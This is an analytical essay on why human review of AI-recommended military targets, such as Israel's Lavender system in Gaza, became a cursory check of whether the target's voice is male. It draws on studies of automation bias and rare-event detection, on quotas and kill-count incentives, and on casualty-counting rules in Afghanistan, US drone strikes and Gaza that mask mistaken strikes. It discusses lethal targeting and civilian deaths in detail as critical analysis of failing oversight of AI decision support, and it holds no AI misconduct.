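Psychologists have studied two habits that could lead even a conscientious officer to approve a target after checking only that the voice is a man's. People often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, and people who already have a machine's answer look less hard for reasons to doubt it.

### Answering an easier question

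The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the first habit in his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture. He and his colleague Shane Frederick called it attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one attribute of a thing judges a related attribute instead, because that one comes to mind more readily.

In one experiment, psychology students read a sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who was clever, tidy and cold. They ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The researchers had told them that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests, so they should have relied mainly on how many students each field had. Instead, their rankings almost exactly matched those of another group, who ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each (correlation 0.97). Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with Lavender's scores, which measure how closely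 a man resembles known militants.

The substitute can be whatever a person has just been thinking about. When students rated their happiness and then said how many dates they had been on in the past month, the two answers were almost unrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. A reviewer who starts by playing a recording can tell immediately whether the speaker is a man, though the recording may contain no evidence of whether he fights.

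Kahneman says that people who substitute one question for another don't notice they have done so, and that they correct or drop the answer once they notice. This fits the Uruzgan drone crew, who spoke of positive identification when they meant seeing a gun. It fits B., the Israeli officer, less well, because he knew what he was checking. Substitution may explain why listening for a man's voice felt like a review at first, but not why officers kept doing it once they knew how little it proved.

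### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of the Patriot missile system, where established practice was to default to the automated settings. The system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people.

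The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

Relying on a good tool is often sensible. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But about 7 percent of the time, an expert abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion, and studies in other branches of medicine have found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent,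 but it made the resulting errors larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. A machine's good record also makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. B. described the same effect among Lavender's reviewers.

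AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial or other incentive to be accurate. This is a serious problem in targeting, where the law may require a reviewer who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one.

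Together, the two habits could reduce a review to checking a single attribute. A reviewer who trusts the software does not look for signs that a man is a civilian. He still has to do something before he approves the file, and the easiest thing to check is whether the speaker is male. The result usually agrees with the machine's recommendation, so the review feels complete. This is an inference from laboratory experiments to war, and none of the experiments described here tested what people choose to check in a target's file.

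Other evidence suggests that the laboratory results may not fully apply to real targeting work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Trained analysts may therefore resist it better than most experimental subjects, though the Washington Post's sources said some of the soldiers in Gaza were poorly trained.

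### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The most direct evidence on soldiers comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer in each real round. After each answer, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

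The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often wrong advice led to a switch, because the AI's advice was correct in about half of the rounds. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate switching rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

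The cadets also showed some signs of trusting machines less. Those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by 27 points. The cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as the public. Yet their overall score for trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's, and they were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They seem to have been selective about what to trust rather than hostile to machines.

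The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which it counts as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the advice confirmed a correct answer they had already given and they had nothing to change.

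It isn't clear that military training protected the cadets. They scored 77 percent during practice, while the public scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but cadets may also differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The answer matters because nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

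The public's answers came from an earlier experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures include people who switched to a correct answer, so they measure how often the AI changed people's answers, not how often it misled them. In the later comparison, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

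The West Point result is encouraging, but the task was much easier than reviewing a target. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, and the picture contained the evidence needed to reject it. The researchers excluded the harder rounds from this analysis because a hidden feature made the answer impossible to verify. Reviewing a target with only a phone recording and a score is more like those harder rounds.

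### Errors that are rare

A list that is mostly right is also hard to check, because people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic experiment, in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but no worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Professionals were not reliably less susceptible than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be inflated. The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether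 they had been right, which reviewers of military targets seldom do.

Israeli staff reportedly found an error rate of 10 percent in Lavender's list. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students checked cell images, 10 percent of which also happened to be the share showing cancerous cells. The students missed 51.1 percent of the images with cancerous cells. Taking the majority answer of seven students made the miss rate even higher, because most students tended to make the same mistake.

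The rarity of errors probably matters little when the analyst is only checking that a target is male, since a woman's voice is hard to miss even when it is rare. It matters more in a fuller review, where she has to notice that a suspect's journeys look like a taxi driver's. After nine correct recommendations, she may be too ready to approve the tenth.

### Changing the task

One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier work on people before testing language models, reports that this reduces over-reliance. But the cadets and the pathologists all judged first, and wrong advice still changed some of their answers. Judging first also means the person has to do the whole task, so the machine no longer saves any labour on that file.

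Simply making people slow down is less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including forced delays and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. A three-minute minimum for each review might therefore achieve little if the reviewer has nothing more to do in that time.

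Whether requiring reasons improves review depends on who has to give them. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations from the machine can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. The experiments here did not test a rule that reviewers must write down their independent evidence.

In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues tested asking people how sure they were. The participants, 290 users of a medical labelling app, looked at cells, a fifth of them cancerous. The pooled yes-or-no answers of nine users missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. Other users gave a probability instead, and the researchers corrected these answers for the bias that users had shown on images with known answers. Misses fell to about 9 percent, and false alarms rose only to about 3 percent. The correction takes no extra time from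 reviewers, but it requires a set of cases with known answers.

Such cases can also serve as planted tests. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a search for rare letters and told people after each one whether they had found it. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a significant increase in false alarms, but people had to inspect a third more images. In another version, people also spent about 6 percent longer on images without a target.

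Airports already do something similar. Screening software inserts fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of bags, tells the screener immediately when one was a test, and identifies staff who need retraining. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each image.

The most important result for targeting is that planting one kind of target did not help people detect a kind that the researchers never planted. If an army tested its reviewers only with women's phones, they would probably get better at noticing women but not male civilians. The army would also have to plant files on civil defence workers, taxi drivers and men using a fighter's old phone. All the files would have to be fictitious, or marked so that nobody could act on them, because a reviewer who failed the test would have approved a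 strike on a civilian.

Only the West Point study among these experiments used military participants, and the paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. Every cadet answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show how much answering first helped. The tests of planted targets and probability estimates used students and app users.

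### When the file does not contain the answer

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on a theory that oversight is effective only if the overseer can intervene, knows enough to recognise an error, is in control of himself, and wants to do the job properly. Better training and planted tests help a reviewer make better use of the evidence he has, and may improve his attention and motivation, but they do not supply facts missing from the file.

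Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. That is less time than B. spent on a target, but they had the students' answers and a model solution, so a careful reader could find a wrong mark. The recording B. heard might not have contained anything to show that the speaker was the fighter's brother, however carefully B. listened. Wood and Rebera argue that judgment can be treated as a finite resource. If so, an army should first use its analysts' time to obtain independent evidence.

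## How institutions reward quick approval

Commanders decide how long analysts spend on each target. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, according to officers who served there, those commanders mainly wanted more targets.

### The demand for targets

On 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The air force then used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials. Intelligence officers came under intense pressure to replace those targets and, according to five officers, were encouraged to propose a certain number each day.

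B., the senior officer who used Lavender, described the same pressure to Abraham. He said his superiors shouted, "Bring us more targets." On days when too few people had a high enough score, officers attacked at a lower threshold. This was the quickest way to meet the demand because the software had already scored almost everyone in Gaza, so officers could add targets without learning anything new about them.

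Some officers responded to the pressure without waiting for an order. When attacks slowed, one officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system. He said this had made sense to him at the time but in retrospect seemed a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions. He had apparently come to see a fall in attacks as a problem he ought to fix.

A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David gave a similar account to a different interviewer. Before the war, his unit only watched people in Gaza, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations. When the war began, it became a targeting unit, and the people it had watched became possible targets. David said the commander felt he needed to "show some kind of success" to keep the military leadership's support, so the unit lowered its standards. Good evidence also became harder to get, because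 the phone networks had failed and people with ties to Hamas's armed wing had got rid of their phones.

Even a limit on strikes can add to the pressure to approve them. On 8 October the high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials told Kingsley that this was a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, the law professor, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military removed the limit two days later, so it can't have had much effect.

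The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said the circumstances of the war were unprecedented and that its forces had consistently followed the law.

### Treating the analyst as a bottleneck

The idea that people were slowing down targeting predates the war. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, wrote the book in 2019 during a sabbatical in the United States. In it, he called human staff a "bottleneck" in both the search for new targets and "decision-making to approve the targets". He argued that AI could "blast open" the bottleneck in wartime. He also wrote that humans would still make the decision to attack.

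Aviv Kohavi, the Israeli military's chief of staff until early 2023, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel software produced 100 a day, a rate 730 times as high. Unless the military also hires hundreds of times as many reviewers, or gives them much better tools, each target will get far less attention than before.

"Bottleneck" is a poor description of the person who approves a target. Like a factory inspector, he slows the process down, but he is there to stop mistakes. The word is fair for an analyst searching by hand through thousands of intercepted calls, because a computer can do that faster and nobody is worse off. If a commander measures a reviewer only by the delay he causes, a reviewer who approves everything immediately will get the best rating.

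Sariel's ideas also changed whom the unit employed. He had predicted that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts within five years. People familiar with the unit told The Washington Post that, under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, double the share a decade earlier. An internal audit had found that some of its language software misunderstood Arabic slang. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, called AI a "game-changer" for pace but doubted that it was one for quality.

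### Less time for less important men

Kingsley reports that several elite intelligence units had more time than others to find small numbers of political leaders and top commanders. Most units, particularly those in the infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to compile a much longer list, mainly of low-ranking militants.

Working out whom a strike might kill could take a lot of effort. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone and listened to the conversations around it. In some cases they could tell which way he was facing and how many floors he had climbed. They could also trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which might take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for such work when the target was junior.

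One of Abraham's sources defended the unequal treatment, saying that you don't want to invest manpower and time in a junior militant. This makes some sense when analysts are scarce. A senior commander does more damage if he survives, and he may take more trouble to hide. If a mistake did nothing worse than waste a bomb, spending more time on the commander would be sensible.

A mistaken strike on a supposed junior militant kills a civilian just as a mistaken strike on a supposed commander does. The mistake is also more likely, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. Even a successful strike gains the military less. One of Abraham's sources called these men "garbage targets" and was surprised that the military wanted to bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier. When a strike would gain little and the evidence is thin, the sensible alternative to a long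 investigation is not to strike.

### Deaths as a measure of success

Soon after 7 October, Sariel began sending his subordinates a daily graph of how many Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives Israel had killed in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, three sources familiar with this "war dashboard" said he presented it as a measure of the army's success. One compared it to "a football game", with officers sitting around watching the numbers go up. Sariel declined to comment and referred the reporters to the military's spokesperson.

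A reviewer may add one to that number by approving a target but adds nothing by clearing a civilian, although he may have saved a family. The sources did not say that anyone ranked analysts by the graph, and the graph may have influenced morale more than decisions. But Itzhak Brik, a retired general who used to investigate soldiers' complaints, said the military had created a measure of success based on how many people were killed, and that officers lied about their numbers as a result. The sociologist Yagil Levy, whose work the London Review of Books summarises, argues that killing had become the main measure of Israeli military effectiveness by the late 2010s, well before Lavender was in use.

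Similarly, U.S. commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead because they had no front line to push forward. Superiors also used the count to judge officers, which could damage the officers' own judgment. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, explains that officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. In that time they could add to the body count, but they could not win over a district or build support for the government.

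In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported deaths. That ratio should have prompted questions, although it does not show how many of the dead were civilians, since survivors can carry weapons away. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, received a promotion and a larger command.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64 percent replied. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 61 percent of respondents said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. According to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, one general wrote that many commanders had made false reports "to prevent their own relief" (removal from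 command).

Headquarters collected more than 180 measures, not just body counts. In *No Sure Victory*, a dissertation on how the Army measured progress, Daddis (2009) calls the popular view that headquarters cared only about bodies an inaccurate simplification. Askonas argues that headquarters' overall body count was probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20 percent, partly because many of the deaths came from artillery and bombing, where the estimates were more careful. He places the worst distortion in the field, among officers whose careers depended on the count.

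The correction makes Vietnam a better parallel for Gaza. An army can collect many sensible measures at headquarters and still have units that focus on only one. A reviewer cares about the number his own superior asks him about in the evening.

### When the measure becomes the goal

Some officers in Vietnam knew they were inflating the count, but people can also lose sight of the goal without any dishonesty. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this habit surrogation, in which managers treat a measure as though it were the thing it stands for. For example, managers at a company that wants satisfied customers may track a survey score and may gradually forget that the score can rise while customers are no happier.

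Surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the goal it represents, an idea that builds on Kahneman and Frederick's work on attribute substitution. In two experiments, Choi and his colleagues found that surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several.

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested whether pay and workplace culture affect surrogation, the tendency to fix on a measure instead of the strategy it represents. Eighty online workers, standing in for managers, made decisions about a short business case. Akinyele randomly assigned them to fixed or performance-related pay, and to a company that valued either control or flexibility. Those on performance-related pay surrogated significantly more. Culture made no significant difference, although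 Akinyele had expected employees of the controlling company to fix on the measure.

The participants worked under very different conditions from officers in a targeting room. They could earn at most nine dollars, no superior was shouting at them, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The Israeli officers described pressure and daily numbers, but not pay linked to targets. Surrogation, like attribute substitution, does not explain B.'s behaviour very well, because he knew how little his check added. It better fits the officers watching the dashboard, who saw a rising line and would have had to remind themselves that it showed deaths the military had attributed to militants, and that the war had other aims.

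If the experimental findings carry over to targeting review, adding a second measure should help. An army could report how many people its reviewers had cleared, and on what evidence, alongside the number of militants killed. If an analyst spent an afternoon finding that a taxi driver had been wrongly listed as a target, that work would then count in the army's reported results.

### Why a quick check suits an organisation

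An army under this kind of pressure needs a review that does not delay strikes, and checking the target's sex is close to ideal. It takes seconds, and almost anyone can do it, because telling a man's voice from a woman's requires no knowledge of Hamas or Arabic. This was an advantage for a unit that had cut its Arabic specialists, though none of the officers gave it as the reason for the check.

The check also leaves a record that a person approved the target. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's data systems. The signature may look much the same whether the review took 20 seconds or five hours. The army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike. In Holder's analysis, the drone crew in Uruzgan could similarly say that it had met its rules of engagement.

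Careful review may leave fewer records than quick approval. After the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, a group led by Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, examined Israel's use of AI there. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the group found the military had not kept data on the possible targets its analysts had rejected. Engineers therefore had plenty of examples of targets but too few of non-targets, which biased the system. Misztal hoped the military had fixed this by 2023. If it hadn't, the software still could not be trained on the targets that analysts had correctly rejected.

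Finally, a quick check spreads the responsibility. One team chooses the training examples and an officer sets the threshold. A reviewer confirms that the target is a man, another person estimates the civilian deaths, and a commander approves the strike. Each of them can reasonably believe that someone else made the important judgment. Avi, a former member of Unit 8200 who helped organise a 2014 letter from reservists refusing to serve, told the London Review of Books that setting an algorithm's parameters from an office was "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". B. was less troubled, saying that the machine did it coldly and "that made it easier".

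Nobody has produced a document showing that the military chose the male check for any of these reasons. It could have spread simply because it was convenient and no one in authority objected.

### The case for speed

Armies sometimes have to act before they are sure. A senior Israeli officer told Kingsley that on 7 October the leadership believed the country faced an existential threat. Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, rockets were falling, and commanders also feared an invasion from Lebanon. A rocket crew that escapes while an analyst looks for a second source may fire again within the hour. Misztal argues more broadly that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war will be and the fewer people will die.

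The law can permit quick approval, because it requires attackers to do only what is feasible, and less is feasible in an emergency. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) calculates from the air force's announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time. If they reviewed every target, each lawyer would have had roughly 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many diligently.

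Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that having a lawyer review every file is good practice when there is time, but that the law does not require it and commanders can learn to apply the rules themselves. He also criticised Elliott for basing such a serious accusation on anonymous sources. Cox is right that a strike is not unlawful just because no lawyer reviewed it. But he also said that his own reviews in Afghanistan had several times prevented strikes that would undoubtedly have killed civilians, which is a good reason to make time for them.

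Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so the main threat from there was rockets. He found it hard to believe that all 3,600 targets were active launch sites, and he thought most of them could have waited for a full review. His argument is persuasive for the first days but weaker for the weeks after Israeli brigades entered Gaza, when a junior fighter who slept at home might attack soldiers the next day.

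Even then, the strikes on homes did not require approval within seconds. B. said the air force would come at five in the morning and bomb all the houses officers had marked. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of the risk to civilians and the strike. An analyst could have used those hours to investigate the man without delaying the strike. Doing this for everyone would have taken far more of the analysts' time, but the military could have started with the people it meant to bomb that night.

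Urgency does not justify what officers did on slow days, when they lowered the threshold because they had run out of targets. They had aircraft to spare, and nobody left on the list met the officers' own standard. Misztal's argument does not justify this either, because killing a civil defence worker does not shorten a war.

B.'s other defence was that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. The military was certainly grieving and angry. Five senior officers described its mood to Kingsley with the same slang phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking an enemy without restraint. But people in that mood also set Lavender's threshold and decided how many names to track, so their anger could consistently affect the software's recommendations. Elliott, unlike B., concludes that legal review should have been stricter than usual after such a trauma.

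The arguments for speed justify using software to search the data, and they justify a very short review when someone is about to fire a rocket. They do not explain why a reviewer with a recording of the target should listen only to determine the target's sex. Some officers, who were fighting the same war and also listening to phone calls, told Kingsley that they would confirm a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

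## How casualty counts hide mistaken targets

An army can find out how often its reviewers approve the wrong people by checking whom its strikes have killed, but only if the check doesn't rely on the same attribute as the review. Suppose a reviewer approves a strike because the target is a man, and the officer who counts the dead lists every man as an enemy. If the target was a civilian taxi driver, the officer will record the mistaken strike as a success.

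Suppose a series of strikes kills 80 men, 30 of them fighters, and 20 women and children. Seventy of the dead are civilians, but an officer who counts every man as an enemy records only 20 civilian deaths. He would record the same number if 60 of the men had been fighters, or if none had. His count rises when strikes kill more women and children, but it can't show whether the men were the right targets.

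Real counting rules are usually less crude. An army may count a man as an enemy unless evidence shows he was a civilian. If investigators clear five of the 50 civilian men, the recorded number of civilians rises to 25. Or an army may count a man as a fighter only when it can identify him as one. If it can identify half of the 30 fighters, it records 15 fighters and 85 civilians, which overstates the civilian deaths by 15. A more accurate record would have a separate column for people whose status is unknown. Here it would hold 60 people, alongside 15 known fighters and 25 known civilians.

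In the earlier calculation, the check for a man's voice left 3,330 wrongly marked men on Lavender's list. If the military had killed all of them and counted dead men as enemies, its records would have shown no mistaken targets, and officers would have had reason to trust the software more.

### A 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan

Operation Haymaker was an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes secret slides about the campaign leaked by an intelligence source. According to the source, every mission began with an attempt to find one person. Killing or capturing that person was called a "jackpot". The military used the label EKIA, "enemy killed in action", for people it killed and counted as enemies.

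Over five months in 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people, and the military labelled all of them EKIA. The slides give a jackpot rate of 70 percent, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 missions. This rate does not depend on how many other people were killed, so it would have been the same if the strikes had killed 1,000 people and still produced 19 jackpots.

Dividing the 19 jackpots by the 155 dead gives a very different figure, about 12 percent. It is unclear from the slides whether the 155 include the 19. The Intercept assumes in its glossary of drone terms that they do, which leaves 136 other dead. If they do not, the share falls to 11 percent. Either way, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the missions' intended targets.

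The 70 percent figure makes the deadlier method look better, though it is a legitimate measure for a commander who needs to know how often a mission gets its intended target. In the same five months, American forces also carried out 27 ground raids, which captured 61 people, killed two and produced 13 jackpots, a success rate of only 48 percent by the slides' measure.

The source told The Intercept that the military labeled a dead man an "enemy killed in action" (EKIA) unless there was evidence that he was not a military-age male or not an unlawful combatant. Under this rule, a man is counted as an enemy when the military has no evidence about him. This will often be the case, because its only view of the place is from the air.

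In one strike, the military recorded the dead man as an enemy before it had confirmed who he was. In October 2012 officers requested approval to kill Qari Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander, and rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. A drone crew watched a man at a compound where Munib was known to sleep, matched his image to intercepted signals linked to Munib, and killed him. The slide reporting the result lists one EKIA, with the jackpot still "pending". The entry also suggests that jackpots count towards the EKIA total.

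Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. If that is true, the drone killed somebody else, whom the slide lists as an enemy. NATO may instead have been misrepresenting the drone strike as a joint operation. The Intercept could not establish which explanation was correct.

None of this shows how many of the 155 were civilians. A Taliban commander often travels with other fighters, whom American forces could lawfully attack, so a strike on five armed men might kill the intended target and four other enemy fighters. The source thought the dead were more likely to be men or teenage boys in groups that the military struck because its target might be among them. He distrusted treating nearness to the target as evidence, but gave no count of his own. The US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment because the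 campaign was still classified.

Other records from the period include some civilian deaths. The Intercept obtained records of American condolence payments for 27 deaths over three financial years in Kunar, one of the two provinces where Haymaker took place. The records do not show whether Haymaker strikes caused any of these deaths. A separate slide covers a year of missions across Afghanistan by the same kind of forces. It lists 1,239 targets and 709 of their associates killed or captured, and 14 civilian casualty "events". The source called the 14 figure highly suspect and said the forces "make the numbers themselves". An event can involve more than one death, so the slide does not give the number of civilians killed.

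The military itself concluded that Haymaker had done only marginal damage to al-Qaeda in the region and that the airstrikes killed about one al-Qaeda target a year. Staff evidently considered more than the 70 percent figure when they judged the strategy, but the slides contain no similar attempt to find out who the other dead were.

American operators also called a strike or raid that "neutralizes a target's phone" a "touchdown", according to The Intercept's glossary. If the target had lent his phone to his brother, a missile that destroyed it would still count as a touchdown. To confirm a jackpot, the military could spend days monitoring communications and asking people on the ground, which at least gave it a chance to find the mistake.

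### What American officials said they counted

The Obama administration used a similar counting rule outside Afghanistan, The New York Times reported in 2012. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *President Obama's Difficult, Deadly Decisions on Counter-Terrorism in Spotlight* (2012), several officials said the rule in effect covered all military-age males in a strike zone unless "explicit intelligence" proved them innocent after their deaths. The Week's *Obama's terrorist 'kill list'* sums up the reasoning as an assumption that people in terrorist hideouts are probably up to no good. Airwars noted at the time that some officials thought this was "false accounting" and took their concerns to the White House.

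The assumption may be right more often than not, for instance at a remote training camp. But the government used it to measure how often its strikes killed civilians, and a measurement based on the assumption can't test whether the assumption was right.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published official totals four years later. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015. It gives 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths, which puts civilians at between 2 and 5 percent of the dead. The summary excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and therefore the Haymaker strikes.

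A footnote in the summary seems to deny the 2012 report. It states that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that "it is not the case" that all of them near a target "are deemed to be combatants". Read literally, this is compatible with the Times report, which also said that officials made exceptions for men whom intelligence had cleared. The summary contradicts the report much more strongly when it states that the non-combatant range includes deaths where there was not enough basis to judge that the person was a combatant. An analyst who follows that rule counts an unknown man as a civilian, the opposite of what the officials had described to the Times.

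The officials may have been wrong, or the rule may have changed. ODNI wrote that its review processes had "evolved over time", but did not say whether anyone had reclassified people killed in the earlier years. It also did not say how much evidence the new rule required. If being seen with a known militant was enough, the new rule could have given much the same result as the old one.

According to ODNI, estimates by non-governmental organisations for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 civilian deaths. Even the lowest estimate is well above the top of the official range. If the official total of all deaths is about right, civilians made up roughly 8 to 35 percent of the dead by these estimates.

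ODNI gave reasonable explanations for the gap between its figures and outside counts. The government has intercepted calls and informants' reports that outsiders never see, so it may know that a man his neighbours called a farmer was also a fighter. Armed groups also feed false stories to local reporters. But ODNI did not break its totals down by strike, so nobody outside the government could compare them with what was known about a particular place.

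In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, New York Times reporter Charlie Savage roughly compared the official figures for civilian deaths with the tolls of two well-known strikes. A strike in Yemen in December 2009 is believed to have killed 41 Bedouin camped next to an al-Qaeda site. A strike in Pakistan in March 2011 killed between 26 and 48 people, most of them apparently villagers who had met to discuss a mining dispute. These two strikes alone would account for all of the lower official figure of 64, leaving no civilian deaths for the other 471 strikes. The upper figure of 116 would leave only a few dozen.

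Savage suspected that the military had left out the adult Bedouin because they sold food to the militants. He asked the Pentagon about a hypothetical case like theirs, and it replied in writing that it would count such people as non-combatants, even if they were inside the military target and knew that it might be attacked. Savage accepted that his theory appeared to be wrong.

The answer is reassuring about the rule, but it makes the low total harder to explain. By the Pentagon's own standard, the Bedouin belonged in the civilian count. The answer also concerned only people outside the armed group. For people who might belong to the group, one sign of membership on ODNI's list is doing work like that of soldiers in a national army. Armies have cooks, so an analyst could use this test to count a militant group's cook as a combatant, whereas the ICRC's guidance treats him as a civilian.

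For the following year, 2016, the government reported 53 strikes that killed 431 to 441 combatants and one non-combatant, and it found no discrepancy with credible reports from non-governmental organisations, according to Just Security. The agreement may mean that the strikes had become more careful, or that outsiders by then had less access to the places where they happened.

### Reports from soldiers in Gaza

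Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli military's figures for dead militants came largely from officers in the field. An official security source told +972 Magazine that the military relied on commanders saying "I killed five terrorists". Ground troops chose many of these people as targets without a recommendation from software, often because of where the person was.

In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published testimony from soldiers in the Netzarim Corridor, a strip across Gaza that the military had occupied. Middle East Eye's *Hundreds of Palestinians indiscriminately shot dead by Israeli soldiers in Gaza* recounts their testimony that commanders had set an unmarked boundary and that soldiers shot anyone who crossed it. One soldier recalled that after his unit shot a 16-year-old, somebody pointed out that the boy had been unarmed. The battalion commander answered that anyone who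 crossed the line was a terrorist, so crossing it was the reason both for shooting a person and for counting him as an enemy.

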